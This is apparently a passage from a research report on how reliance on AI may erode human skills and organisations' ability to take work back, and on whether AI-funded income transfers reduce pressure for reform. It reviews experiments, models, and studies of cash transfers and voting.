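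A skill is also worth keeping if someone may have to take over when the tool fails. Bastani and colleagues note that overreliance on autopilot led the US Federal Aviation Administration to recommend that pilots minimise their use of it, so that they could still fly safely when it malfunctioned. The recommendation reflects a regulator's judgment of the risk and doesn't measure how much skill pilots had lost. Similarly, a programmer may never need to write Trio code from memory, but somebody has to notice when the AI's version is wrong. Shen and Tamkin found the largest skill gap in finding errors in code.

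### When AI help improves later unaided work

Other experiments have found that people learn more with AI. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes in supervised computer rooms to study blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words. Half could use any AI tools they liked, including ordinary ChatGPT. All the students then took a test without AI, and about a week later they took another test and wrote a second essay, again without AI.

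On the first test, students who had been allowed to use AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3 per cent. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead, so about three-quarters of the gain had lasted. Their first essays were hardly better than the other students', even though AI had written some of the text. Their second essays, which they wrote alone, were clearer and more relevant to the question.

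The gain seems to come from how the students used their time. Those with AI spent 12 per cent less time on writing and 10 per cent more on reading and searching, while their total time stayed the same. They also enjoyed the work more. They used ChatGPT most often to explain concepts.

This experiment has weaknesses too. Each test had only five questions. AI access led to more rule-breaking on the first test, although Contractor and Reyes calculate that cheating explains at most a modest part of the gain. A week is short, though longer than most of these studies allowed. The students learned facts and arguments about a topic, not a procedure such as solving equations or examining a bowel. The evidence on comparable students is also divided. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 trial by André Barcaui in which undergraduates who had used AI for coursework did worse later.

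The instructions may explain part of the contrast with the programming trial. Shen and Tamkin asked people to finish quickly and paid them the same regardless of what they learned. Contractor and Reyes told students that the purpose was to learn, and paid them partly by performance. AI lets people stop sooner or think less when their goal is to finish, but it can free time for study when their goal is to learn. No experiment has varied only the instructions, but the Chinese students who used AI without cutting their homework time fit this explanation.

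*ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment with 274 people across four mathematics subject areas. Those who received help written by ChatGPT improved by 17 per cent, compared with about 2 per cent for those who practised without help. Help written by human tutors produced smaller gains than ChatGPT's, but the difference was not statistically significant.

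This result doesn't necessarily contradict the Turkish one, because the comparison groups differed, and AI can easily be better than no help without being better than a good textbook. The Turkish students without AI had their textbook and notes, whereas a learner who gets stuck with no help may learn nothing.

Strömberg and colleagues describe a more demanding comparison, an experiment by Kestin and colleagues (2025) in which first-year physics students at Harvard learned more, in less time, from a specially designed AI tutor than from active learning in class. The students were highly motivated and the tutor followed established teaching principles, so the experiment shows what AI can do under better conditions than those in the Chinese data, which came from teenagers using ordinary tools at home.

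Contractor and Reyes cite a study of customer-support agents by Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025), which found that AI assistance helped the agents learn. An agent who sees a good suggested reply gets an example to imitate and still has to handle the conversation, so this kind of assistance adds to practice instead of replacing it.

### Which skills have declined, and over what periods?

Only one of these studies found a decline in a professional skill people had already mastered. In the three months after AI entered routine use, experienced endoscopists in Poland found fewer adenomas without AI than they had before, but other changes during those months may explain the drop. The Norwegian doctors showed no significant decline when researchers tested them after removing the AI.

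There is stronger evidence that people learn less when AI does their practice for them. Randomised experiments found this effect within a single session for school mathematics and within about an hour for a new programming library. In the Chinese data, the gap in monthly exams grew for six months and the gap in entrance exams grew for about two years, but the students were not randomly assigned to use AI. Randomised experiments also found that adults solved fewer fraction problems and answered fewer reading questions correctly after 10 to 15 minutes with AI, but nobody has shown that this effect lasts beyond the session.

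None of the studies followed skilled adults who relied on a chatbot or coding assistant every day for a year or more and then had to work without it. "Shifting the burden" would predict the greatest loss of skill in that case.

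## Can lost skill leave people unable to take work back from AI?

A decline in skill matters less if people can reverse it when they need to. It becomes a trap if they can no longer take the work back from AI, or if they never see a good enough reason to try.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this danger in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an article about operators of automated industrial plants. Designers automate the routine work and leave the operator to take over when something goes wrong. But the operator no longer gets practice from routine work, and the problems the machine can't handle tend to be unusual and need more skill than routine work did. Making the machine more reliable reduces the operator's practice further. Bainbridge also pointed out that the operators of her day had learned by running plants by hand, and that their successors would lack this experience.

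Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, turn her argument into a formula. It gives the share of the work that an employer must pass through a worker, instead of leaving it to AI, to keep the worker's skill from falling:

required share = γ / (φπ + γ)

Here π is the probability that the AI fails, γ is the rate at which skill erodes when the AI does the work, and φ is the rate at which the worker learns by staying involved. In the paper's main example, γ is 0.3, φ is 0.5 and the AI fails 45 per cent of the time, so the required share is 57 per cent. If the AI failed 5 per cent of the time, the share would be 92 per cent, and if it failed 1 per cent of the time, the share would be 98 per cent.

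This result depends on how people learn. The formula assumes that they learn most from an AI that sometimes works and sometimes fails, because they need good output to study and failures to practise on. Singh and colleagues also consider people who learn just by working alongside a functioning AI. In that case, the required share would be 37.5 per cent however reliable the AI was, and Bainbridge's irony would no longer arise.

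### Why an employer may let skill decline

Singh and colleagues mainly ask how much output an employer will give up to keep workers in practice. In their model, the AI does the work better than the worker, so keeping the worker involved lowers output now. The employer gains only later, if the AI fails and the worker has to step in.

The model covers two periods. In the example, the AI, if it works at all, completes half of a standard workload correctly in the first period. Solving the equations with the paper's numbers shows that how much practice the employer gives workers depends heavily on how often it expects the AI to fail in the second period. If the employer expects a failure rate of 35 per cent, it wants each worker to be able to complete about a quarter of the workload unaided, so it gives the weakest workers the most practice and lets the skills of the strongest erode. If it expects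 a failure rate of 30 per cent, it keeps nobody in practice.

The employer builds much less skill than it could because more skilled workers command higher wages. Workers can also take their skill to another job, so part of its value goes to them or to their next employer. Their freedom to leave makes employers invest even less in skill if workers care little about how much a job builds. If workers care a great deal, employers may compete by offering more practice, mostly to those already close to the AI's level.

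Two features of the model make neglect more attractive than it might be in practice. The employer doesn't plan beyond the second period, and a failure costs it only the revenue from unfinished work. A hospital or an electricity company could lose far more, so it would have reason to keep people in practice even if failures were rarer.

### When people keep choosing AI

People often decide for themselves how much to delegate. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model someone who does this by comparing results. The model tracks the person's skill, s, and the share of tasks they delegate, p. The AI's skill, a, stays fixed, and both skills run from 0 to 1. With the paper's standard settings, the equations are:

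s′ = s(1 − s)[(1 − p)(1 − s) − 2ps]

p′ = 3p(1 − p)[(1 − s)² − (1 − a)²]

In the first equation, (1 − p)(1 − s) represents learning from the tasks people do themselves, and 2ps represents forgetting caused by delegation. In the second, people delegate more when their own errors are larger than the AI's, and less when their errors are smaller. Together the equations form a reinforcing loop, because more delegation lowers skill, which leads people to delegate more.

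The table shows the result for two people who start out exactly as skilled as an AI with a = 0.5. At first, one delegates 25 per cent of her tasks and the other 40 per cent. The units of time are arbitrary.

| Time | Light user's skill | Light user's share delegated | Heavier user's skill | Heavier user's share delegated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 25% | 0.50 | 40% |
| 5 | 0.65 | 12% | 0.36 | 64% |
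| 10 | 0.82 | 1% | 0.11 | almost 100% |
| 20 | 0.93 | almost 0% | 0.04 | almost 100% |

If both had kept delegating the same share of tasks, their skills would have settled at 0.60 and 0.43, a modest difference. They end up far apart because each keeps adjusting how much to delegate based on the results.

For people exactly as skilled as the AI, the tipping point is a share of (1 − a)/(1 + a), or one-third of their tasks here. If a, the AI's skill, rises to 0.8, the tipping point drops to 11 per cent, and at 0.9 it drops to 5 per cent. It is lower still for people less skilled than the AI. Better AI therefore widens the range of starting conditions that lead to low skill, and a habit that was safe may become unsafe as AI improves.

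Huang and Vishnoi also prove that anyone who starts out less skilled than the AI will eventually do worse with it than they would have done without it. The proof assumes that practice leads to perfection. Someone who never used AI would reach a skill of 0.90 by time 10 and would eventually overtake any AI that makes mistakes. The conclusion doesn't follow for tasks where even the best people can't match the AI.

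The heavier user could also recover. If the AI disappeared at time 20, practice would bring her skill from 0.04 back to 0.5 in about four units of time (solving the first equation with p = 0). While the AI is available, she doesn't practise, because at every moment it does better work than she would. She is trapped mostly by a loss of pressure to practise, even though her skill has almost gone. Huang and Vishnoi present the model as qualitative and have not calibrated it to real learners.

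### When better AI lowers output

*Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) shows how losing skill can reduce what people produce even if they keep the AI and it works well. In the paper's model, people choose how much effort to put in, and more effort makes them more likely to reach a higher skill level. Skill also decays at a constant rate. AI reduces the effort people need today, so fewer of them become highly skilled.

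A small example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose there are only novices and experts. Output depends on total input, which is the sum of a person's effort, their expertise and the AI's help. The first 10 units of input produce one unit of output each, and further units produce half a unit each. An expert's knowledge counts as 20 units of input, and a novice's as none. A person would give up 0.8 units of output to avoid one unit of effort, so novices work until their total input reaches 10 and experts make no extra effort. Novices become experts at a rate of 0.02 per period plus 0.1 for each unit of effort, and experts lose expertise at a rate of 1.

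| Input from the AI | Effort by each novice | Experts in the long run | Average output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 50% | 12.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 34% | 12.6 |
| 8 | 2 | 18% | 11.6 |
| 10 | 0 | 2% | 10.2 |
| 15 | 0 | 2% | 12.7 |

A little help from AI raises output slightly, but more help lowers it because the AI replaces the effort that would have produced experts. Once novices have stopped making any effort, further improvements in AI can only raise output, and at 15 units output is back above its original level. A fall in output may therefore be temporary if AI keeps improving, though by then hardly anyone could do the work without AI.

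The decline happens only if skills fade quickly and depend heavily on effort. Aouad and colleagues think it is unlikely for foundational skills, which fade slowly, and more likely for new or advanced ones, such as using an unfamiliar programming library. Their main model assumes that people think only about the present, but they report that the result also holds, with changes, for people who plan ahead.

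The paper also describes a separate problem with unreliable AI. If the AI's good answers get better but it fails just as often, people may put in less effort before they know whether it will work this time. Output can then fall even if nobody's skill changes. The theorems show that both outcomes are possible, but not how common they are.

### How strong is the case for irreversible loss?

*The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) makes the most alarming claims. In its model, people delegate more when the AI is more capable than they are and when others delegate too. Delegation erodes their capability, which makes the AI more attractive. People relearn through practice, but those who have lost almost all their capability relearn slowly at first, because learning builds on what they already know.

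Park and colleagues simulated a population of 100 people. Average capability stayed above 0.8 when the AI's capability was below 0.80, but was 0.59 when the AI's capability was 0.85 and 0.16 when it was 0.90. They call 0.85 a critical threshold and describe the dependence beyond it as irreversible. In the simulation, an AI that was unavailable a quarter of the time left people 2.7 times as capable as one that never failed, as we would expect from Bainbridge's argument.

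This model is tied more closely to data than the others discussed here, but the data don't support its main claims. Park and colleagues estimated how fast people forget from a single reported decline in each of four fields: school mathematics, colonoscopy, navigation and flying. A curve with one adjustable rate can fit any single decline. The school figure comes from the Turkish experiment, which measured failure to learn rather than forgetting. For flying, they treat a 38 per cent failure rate among pilots on basic tasks as a 38 per cent loss of ability.

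Park and colleagues also fitted the model to mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. The fit is close, but it uses internet adoption rather than AI use, and schools changed in many other ways over those years. They acknowledge that current evidence supports their decay rates but not the threshold or the existence of two stable states.

The paper also seems to overstate how long recovery would take, which weakens its claim of irreversibility. An appendix puts the time needed to rebuild capability from zero to 0.5, with all AI removed, at about 2,000 units. This figure seems to assume that learning stays as slow as it is at the start, but in the paper's own equation learning speeds up as capability returns. Solving that equation gives about 92 units, and the main text reports 78 for a similar case. Even if each unit were a month, 92 units would be less than eight years,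 whereas the paper warns of centuries.

The 92-unit recovery assumes that a small ability to relearn, set at 1 per cent, survives when everything else is lost. Recovery takes less than 30 units if 25 per cent survives, but capability stays at zero forever if nothing does. The loss is therefore irreversible only if nobody and nothing is left to learn from, which is easier to imagine for an organisation or a rare craft than for a person who has become rusty.

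### Everyone a little worse, or two separate groups

Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, model a population whose members copy whatever seems to work best for others. People gain skill by working alone and lose it by using AI, so AI becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. A balancing loop works against this, because AI-assisted work becomes less original, and so less valuable, when everybody uses similar tools.

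If the reinforcing loop is stronger, the population can lock itself into using AI. In one example, a fully skilled person working alone earns 1. As the benefit of AI gradually rises, most people keep working alone until it reaches about 0.96, and then the population switches to AI. If the benefit later declines, people don't switch back until it falls to about 0.79.

A simpler version of the model, which gives everyone the average skill, has two stable states over a much wider range, from 0.33 to 0.92. Tracking individuals narrows the range because people who still work alone keep their skills, so working alone remains a good choice for them even when average skill has fallen.

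But the gap in skill between people who stay skilled and people who rely on AI then widens. Its size depends on how long people keep the same habit relative to how fast skill fades. Suppose an unused skill loses half its strength in two months. By the paper's formula, the gap is about 7 per cent of its possible maximum if people typically keep the same habit for a week, and about 68 per cent if they keep it for six months. In one comparison, 40 per cent of people used AI and average skill was 0.6 throughout. Nearly everyone's skill was close to 0.6 when people changed habits quickly, but most people had close to full skill or none when they changed slowly.

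Frigerio and colleagues treat this polarisation as a harm, and it does harm equality. But it may help people take work back from AI, because a divided population still contains experts who can do the difficult work and teach the others. If everyone's skills had declined equally, there might be no such experts. The model's values are illustrative, and Frigerio and colleagues suggest how future studies could measure them.

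The five models mostly describe people who don't want to take the work back, rather than people who can't. The table shows what the models' equations imply if the AI vanished and everyone had to do the work themselves.

| Model | Why people or employers keep relying on AI | What happens to skill if the AI disappears | Use of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | Practice lowers the employer's output today | It stays where it is, because in the main version people don't learn without an AI that sometimes works | Illustrative values in the main example |
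| Huang and Vishnoi | The AI's results are better than their own | It returns with practice | Illustrative values |
| Aouad and colleagues | The AI saves effort | It returns as people make more effort | Theorems about what is possible |
| Park and colleagues | The AI is more capable and others use it | It returns slowly, or never if no ability to relearn survives | Decay rates fitted to data, threshold untested |
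| Frigerio and colleagues | AI pays better once skill has fallen | It returns with practice | Illustrative values |

### How an organisation can lose the ability to take over

An organisation can lose an ability through staff turnover alone, as in the earlier example of an insurance branch whose trainees never learn to settle complex claims. Suppose a company has 100 programmers who can all program without AI. Ten per cent of the staff leave each year, and their replacements learn only how to direct AI. The number who can still program without AI falls to about 59 after five years, 35 after ten and 12 after 20.

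If the company then had to work without AI, those people would also have to teach the rest. Suppose each of them can train one colleague over two years, who can then train others. Starting with 35 skilled people, the company needs about four years to restore all 100, and starting with 12 it needs about six. Recovery would really take longer, because this ignores further departures and the work left undone while people teach.

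The company may also have stopped giving beginners the work they used to learn from. In many occupations, juniors start with simple tasks, such as routine insurance claims or small software repairs, and AI can take over those tasks early. To train juniors this way again, managers would have to give them work that the AI could do faster, and they may be reluctant to do that while the AI is working well.

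Written records could make up for some of the lost experience, but only if someone keeps them. A programmer who builds a system usually knows why it works the way it does and can explain this to a successor. When AI writes the system, the reasons may have appeared only in a conversation that nobody saved. Park and colleagues give documentation, training programmes and apprenticeships as examples of what preserves an institution's ability to relearn.

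#### Reviewers who can't judge the work

People can take over only if somebody notices that they need to. Noticing is easy in Singh and colleagues' model, because the AI either works or visibly fails. In practice, an AI can produce work that looks finished but contains a mistake, and the organisation relies on a reviewer to spot it. Shen and Tamkin found that spotting mistakes was the skill with the largest gap between programmers who had learned with AI and those who had learned without it.

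Better AI can hide a decline in reviewers' skill. If 5 per cent of an AI's changes contain a serious error and reviewers catch 80 per cent of these, then 1 per cent of all changes are approved with a serious error. Suppose a better AI makes serious errors in 2 per cent of changes, but the reviewers are now out of practice and catch 40 per cent of them. The share of changes approved with a serious error rises to 1.2 per cent. Because the reviewers find far fewer errors, a manager could easily conclude that the code has improved.

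*Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (Di Santi and Florida, 2026) proposes detecting such a decline by testing people periodically with the AI switched off and dividing the change in their scores by the time between tests. A reviewer whose score drops from 80 to 74 points in six months has a drift of −1 point a month. The paper tries the measure only in simulations.

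Singh and colleagues cite a 2026 Boston Consulting Group survey in which about half of business leaders said they had already observed deskilling, and more than 60 per cent expected it to become a real threat within three to five years. The survey recorded leaders' opinions and did not measure skill.

#### Companies that build AI

Companies that develop AI are now among the heaviest users of AI-written code. Singh and colleagues report that AI generates about three-quarters of new code at Google, up from about half in late 2025, and that engineers approve it. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Both figures come from the companies themselves.

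Knowing that AI writes 80 per cent of the code doesn't tell us how much practice people have lost. If the total amount of code rose fivefold, people would be writing as much as before. If it doubled, they would be writing about 40 per cent as much, and if it stayed the same, about 20 per cent. The figure also doesn't show how closely people read the AI's code, or whether they could repair it on their own.

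The change at Anthropic took little more than a year, so most of its experienced programmers must have learned their trade before AI wrote much of the code. Like the plant operators Bainbridge described, they supervise with skills they gained by doing the work. Even if these companies could take the work back today, they might not be able to in ten years, when more of their staff will have learned with AI from the start.

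The stakes are unusual because some of this code helps to build and test the next AI models. If the people responsible for the code can't judge it, they may have to rely on AI to check it.

### Can people relearn in time?

People can often relearn a skill faster than they first learned it, which is the best reason to doubt that losing it leaves them unable to take work back from AI. Park and colleagues assume that individuals keep a substantial part of what they once knew, and cite in support a study of people who had learned Spanish at school up to 50 years earlier. The Norwegian endoscopists also showed no significant loss of skill when they worked without AI again, although they may not have relied on it much.

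Whether relearning is fast enough depends on how much warning people get. A pilot whose autopilot fails may have seconds, and a hospital whose diagnostic software goes down may have hours. A company whose AI supplier doubles its prices may have months, which could be enough for out-of-practice programmers to regain their skills but not for people who never learned to program.

Relearning also takes time away from current work, and an organisation that has just lost its AI will have less time than usual. In the backlog model earlier in this report, staff recovered their capacity by working through the backlog, but it first grew far beyond its original size. An organisation that can't tolerate such a backlog needs people who are already in practice.

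### Can AI teach people to do without it?

Several experiments have found that people can learn well from AI when it explains or gives hints instead of doing the task. Huang and Vishnoi added learning from AI to their model by letting people learn from the AI's output even while they delegate. A person who delegates everything then keeps some skill. If this learning is as strong as the forgetting, she ends up with half the AI's skill instead of none. The low-skill state still exists but is less severe, and half the AI's skill might be enough to recognise some bad work.

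Teaching by AI only helps if people learn before they need the skill. An AI that is unavailable can't teach anyone, and one that misunderstands a problem may teach its students the same mistake. People also need a reason to study something the AI already does for them. Better teaching could make up for much of the lost capacity, but it doesn't restore the pressure to learn that people felt when they had to do the work themselves.

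### Can a second AI be the fallback?

If the main worry is that an AI service will break down, a second service may be a better backup than people who are out of practice. Suppose each of two services is unavailable for 1 per cent of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If their breakdowns are unrelated, both will be down together for less than an hour a year. If one breakdown in ten affects both, perhaps because they use the same data centre, both will be down together for over nine hours a year. That is still much better than relying on one service, and many organisations could wait until a service is restored.

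A backup also makes human skill harder to maintain, because people step in less often. In Singh and colleagues' example, reducing the failure rate from 5 to 1 per cent raises the share of work needed to preserve skill from 92 to 98 per cent. As with Meadows's smallpox vaccine, an organisation might reasonably let the skill lapse, but it would then depend on both services remaining available and affordable.

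A second AI helps less when the first makes a mistake than when it breaks down. Two systems trained on similar material may make the same error, and their agreement would then give people false confidence. If they disagree about whether some code is safe, somebody still has to work out which is right.

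## Do income transfers reduce the pressure for structural reform?

Workers have bargaining power because employers and governments need their work. If AI takes over much of that work, workers could lose this power, and it might be harder to recover than a lost skill, which often returns with practice. Income transfers are an obvious remedy, but some critics think they would shift the burden, because recipients may stop pressing for a say in who owns AI and how companies use it.

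The claim is a chain of four links:

1. AI displaces labour, so many people lose their wages.
2. Income transfers, which are regular payments from the state or a public fund, relieve the hardship.
3. Relief lowers the demand for structural reform, meaning changes in who owns AI or who holds political power.
4. People who no longer have economic leverage can't win those reforms later, or even defend the transfers.

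In the archetype's terms, hardship is the symptom, transfers are the symptomatic fix and structural reform is the fundamental solution. Pressure for reform falls when people demand it less, and their capacity to achieve it falls as they lose leverage. In the insurance example, the fix itself drove away the skilled adjusters, but here automation destroys people's leverage and would do so even without transfers. Transfers do lasting harm only if they persuade people to wait while their leverage disappears, or if depending on the payments weakens people further.

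As an invented example, suppose workers' leverage starts at 100 and falls by 10 per cent a year, and a campaign for reform needs leverage of at least 50 to succeed, so it has to succeed within six years. If payments keep people content for the first three years, they still have time to campaign, but after eight years their leverage would be too low. Without payments the deadline would be the same, but people would have more reason to meet it.

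### Why institutions have served people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case that leverage could disappear. The title refers to people losing their influence over society through many small steps, without a sudden AI takeover. The paper argues that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions can't run without human work.

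In the United States, workers have received about 60 per cent of national income for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent of the economy. Companies make what people want because people have money to spend, and most people earn that money by doing useful work. Governments also need people, as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need gave rulers a reason to educate their citizens and extend their political rights. This dependence also limits rulers, since soldiers and officials can refuse orders.

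The main comparison is with rentier states, which are funded by income such as oil revenue instead of taxes on their citizens. Their governments can ignore most people and buy the loyalty of a few important groups. A government funded by taxes from AI companies might be in the same position.

Kulveit and colleagues then apply this to redistribution. If the state taxes AI and supports people without work, the job of making the economy serve people passes from markets to the state. They call this shifting the burden, and in Meadows's terms the state is an intervenor. The state also gains power over the people it supports, because it can threaten to stop paying them.

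This argument is mostly about governments' incentives, which could change even if every citizen kept campaigning. So it gives much more support to the claim that people lose leverage when they lose work than to the claim that relief weakens demand for reform. Kulveit and colleagues suggest funding redistribution with progressive taxes on AI revenue, but they expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, because companies will look for ways around them and countries that give up AI's economic benefits may fall behind others.

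### Who wants to share AI's profits?

Several 2026 proposals would give the public a share of the money AI makes. OpenAI suggested a public wealth fund, according to Futurism's *OpenAI Says Not to Worry About UBI, Because It Has Another Idea*. The fund would invest in AI companies and in firms that use AI, and it could pay the returns directly to citizens. In *A Piece of the Machine* (2026), the British member of parliament Liam Byrne calls for a National AI Dividend Fund. Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, predicts a "universal high income". The New Republic objects that abundance alone wouldn't guarantee such an income, because governments would have to enact it and would need wide political support to do so.

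A bill that US senator Bernie Sanders introduced in June 2026 would combine payments to the public with public control over AI firms. According to The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Unveils Plan for Public Ownership of AI*, leading AI firms with at least $200 million in annual revenue would hand over half of their stock to a fund worth about $7 trillion. The fund would pay out 5 per cent a year, which Sanders puts at more than $1,000 per person. A seven-member commission would manage the fund and could use its voting shares to block companies' decisions. In July, Tilo (2026) reported in *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses* that most Americans in a poll said AI firms should hand over half of their stock.

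Much of the criticism concerns universal basic income (UBI), a regular, unconditional payment to every citizen. Liu, in *Beyond Redistribution*, accepts that UBI would help displaced workers, but argues that technology executives use it to make automation seem inevitable, so that workers argue over compensation while executives decide which jobs to automate. Her alternatives include stronger unions, employee ownership and different rules on intellectual property.

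Liu also suggests that companies may automate more aggressively if they know the state will support the people they replace. This would be a fix that fails, because transfers would add to the displacement that made them necessary. But this would happen only if companies would otherwise hold back. A company saves the wages of the staff it replaces whether or not the state supports them. Transfers would change its decision mainly by making a public backlash, or a law against automation, less likely.

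Other critics focus on who is proposing the transfers. *AI, Universal Basic Income, and Power* (2025) points out that much of the recent attention to UBI has come from powerful people in technology, not from community organisations. *The Great AI Con*, a blog post, calls corporate support for UBI a Trojan horse meant to "forestall systemic reform". Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want insurance against regulation, among other things. Even if these suspicions are right, a company's motive doesn't determine the effect of the money, because people could spend it on things that add to the pressure for reform, such as union dues.

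A wealth fund could reduce pressure for reform in a more specific way, because people who receive a dividend from AI profits have a reason to oppose rules that reduce those profits. The New Republic warns that the Sanders plan would tie taxpayers to the success of companies that displace workers and build unpopular data centres. Under that plan, though, people would have only a weak reason to oppose such rules. If a safety law cut the value of the companies by 10 per cent, each person would lose about $100 a year. People would have a much stronger reason if they lived entirely on the dividend.

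The Heritage Foundation's *Why Universal Basic Income Is Still a Bad Idea* makes a different objection, that UBI would leave people dependent and take away the satisfaction of earning success. This objection would apply even if transfers had no effect on reform.

### How much work has AI displaced, and how much would transfers help?

The first step in the chain, a loss of work, is still mostly a forecast. Bourne (2026), in *Debatable*, accepts that AI is taking over some tasks and reducing entry-level hiring in some industries, but considers mass unemployment speculative. He sees little point in debating an expensive new entitlement for a disaster that hasn't happened. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming that AI will keep advancing without interruption. If progress stalled while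 employers still needed many people, workers would keep much of their leverage.

These doubts weaken the forecast, but the question still matters. If people do lose their leverage when they lose their work, they will have to secure reforms before mass unemployment arrives, while the need for reform is still in dispute.

How much relief transfers provide depends on their size. Five per cent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of roughly 340 million Americans. A worker who loses a $40,000 salary and receives $1,030 is still in serious trouble and has good reason to demand more, so a payment this small is unlikely to reduce the pressure for reform much.

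Larger payments might reduce the pressure for reform, but they would require a much larger change in who receives the income from AI. Paying every American $12,000 a year would cost about $4.1 trillion annually, more than half the value of the Sanders fund. To cover that with a 5 per cent annual payout, the fund would need to hold about $82 trillion. A country that built such a fund would already have carried out a major reform, at least of ownership or taxation. The critics' fear is therefore strongest for payments that are big enough to live on but leave control of AI companies unchanged.

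### Do people who receive money demand less?

In *Regulating the Poor* (1971), Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward argued that American governments expanded relief when mass unemployment led to disorder, then cut it back once order returned. In their view, officials use relief to calm people and lose interest in paying for it once that has worked. Their argument supports both the fear that transfers reduce pressure for reform and the fear that the transfers themselves won't last.

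But a government's reason for paying relief doesn't show how recipients respond to it. Piven and Cloward saw relief as something poor people could use to win a larger reform. In 1966 they urged people to claim every benefit they were entitled to, in order to overload the welfare system and force the government to introduce a guaranteed income.

#### A large experiment with cash

The most direct test is a randomised experiment in the United States, in which non-profit organisations gave 1,000 low-income adults $1,000 a month for three years and 2,000 others $50 a month. David Broockman and colleagues report the political results in *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior*. OpenResearch, which ran the study, says in its summary, *Key Findings*, that the evidence came from repeated surveys, official voting records and five rounds of interviews.

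The recipients didn't vote less or become less engaged, which is evidence against the idea that relief makes people less interested in politics. They didn't vote more either, although richer Americans vote more than poorer ones. The estimates were precise enough to rule out an effect as large as that gap.

The study also measured what people wanted from government, which matters more for this claim than voting does. Recipients' political preferences largely stayed the same. Richer people tend to hold more conservative views on economics, so the payments might have reduced support for redistribution, but the estimates again ruled out a change as large as the usual difference between richer and poorer people. In interviews, almost all recipients said the money hadn't changed how much they took part in politics.

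A few attitudes changed slightly. Recipients felt more favourable towards their state's governor, who had nothing to do with the payments, and their feelings towards their own and other racial groups rose by about 2 points on a scale of 0 to 100. The researchers think people in a better mood may judge everyone more kindly. This resembles a loss of pressure for reform, since contented people may forgive a government that has done nothing for them, but recipients' votes and policy preferences didn't change. Some evidence also suggested that recipients came to see work as more important, including as a condition for government help. In an economy with few jobs, that attitude could weaken support for unconditional payments.

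The experiment can't rule out every version of the claim. Recipients knew the payments would end after three years, so they still had reason to care about wages and welfare. Only 1,000 people received the money, so any protest movement around them continued as before. If a whole country received payments, people might find fewer neighbours willing to protest with them. The money also came from private donors, and OpenResearch suggests that people may respond differently when they see the government as the source of their income.

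#### Payments from a government

*Policy feedback and voter turnout* (Hirvonen, Schafer and Tukiainen, 2024) studied a basic income experiment in Finland. Starting in January 2017, the government paid 2,000 randomly chosen unemployed people €560 a month for two years. A comparison group of about 173,000 unemployed people received roughly the same amount in ordinary benefits, but they lost these benefits if they found a job and risked penalties if they stopped looking for one. The basic income had no such conditions.

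The basic income raised turnout in local elections by about 3 percentage points, from 36 per cent in the comparison group. Among people who vote only sometimes, it raised turnout by 6 to 8 points. Recipients still voted at a higher rate than the comparison group in national elections held after the payments had ended.

Only the recipients who found jobs were better off financially, because they kept the basic income on top of their wages, yet their turnout didn't rise. The increase in turnout seems to have come from people who stayed unemployed and received about the same money with fewer demands. This comparison is less reliable than the main result, since people who find jobs differ from people who don't. But surveys also found that recipients had more trust in politics and more confidence that they could influence it.

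In both the Finnish and American results, extra money by itself did little to change whether adults voted, while in Finland the way officials treated people seemed to matter. Hirvonen and colleagues cite earlier research by Joe Soss on an American welfare programme for poor families, which found that recipients voted less because dealing with the programme taught them that government didn't listen to people like them. A transfer that comes with close supervision could therefore weaken people politically even if the same amount without supervision would not.

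#### Effects on the next generation

Transfers may matter more to children than to adults. *Family Income and the Intergenerational Transmission of Voting Behavior* (Akee, Copeland and colleagues, 2018) used a long-running study of families in western North Carolina. Partway through the study, a casino opened on the Eastern Cherokee reservation, and adult members of the tribe began receiving a share of the profits, averaging about $4,700 a year. Other families in the area didn't qualify, so they served as a comparison.

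The payments didn't affect whether parents voted. But among children from the poorer families, who were teenagers when the money started, turnout in adulthood rose by 8 to 20 percentage points, depending on their age and the measure used. Children from better-off families showed no change. Akee and colleagues think finishing high school on time and gaining social skills may explain part of the effect. The later, peer-reviewed version, *Human Capital and Voting Behavior across Generations* (Akee, Copeland and colleagues, 2020), also found no effect on parents.

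Families weren't randomly assigned to receive this money, and a new casino can change a community in other ways. Still, the result is the opposite of what the claim implies. A permanent income might leave today's adults no more or less politically active but make their children more active, though only after about ten years. If leverage disappeared as quickly as in the earlier illustration, those children would become voters too late to use it.

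#### Evidence that payments reduce voting

The clearest result on the other side comes from Alaska. In a preliminary draft, *Do carbon dividends decrease political participation?*, Mahdavi (2019) examined a state programme that paid $100 a month from oil revenue to long-term residents aged 65 or over. Some applicants were approved just before the 1976 election and others just after, partly because of how the office sorted the forms. Among 448 registered voters, those who got their first payment before the election were 10 to 20 percentage points less likely to vote.

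Mahdavi suggests that people with new money may prefer to spend election day on something else, such as a hunting trip. The effect on turnout is very large for such a small payment. It is also an effect of when people were paid, since both groups of applicants eventually got the bonus. Mahdavi's reasoning implies that the difference should fade once everyone is receiving the bonus, so the draft gives little reason to expect a permanent fall in participation. Hirvonen and colleagues cite a later study by Hannah Loeffler, which found that Alaska's yearly payments to all residents increased turnout.

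| Study | Payment | Change in voting |
|---|---|---|
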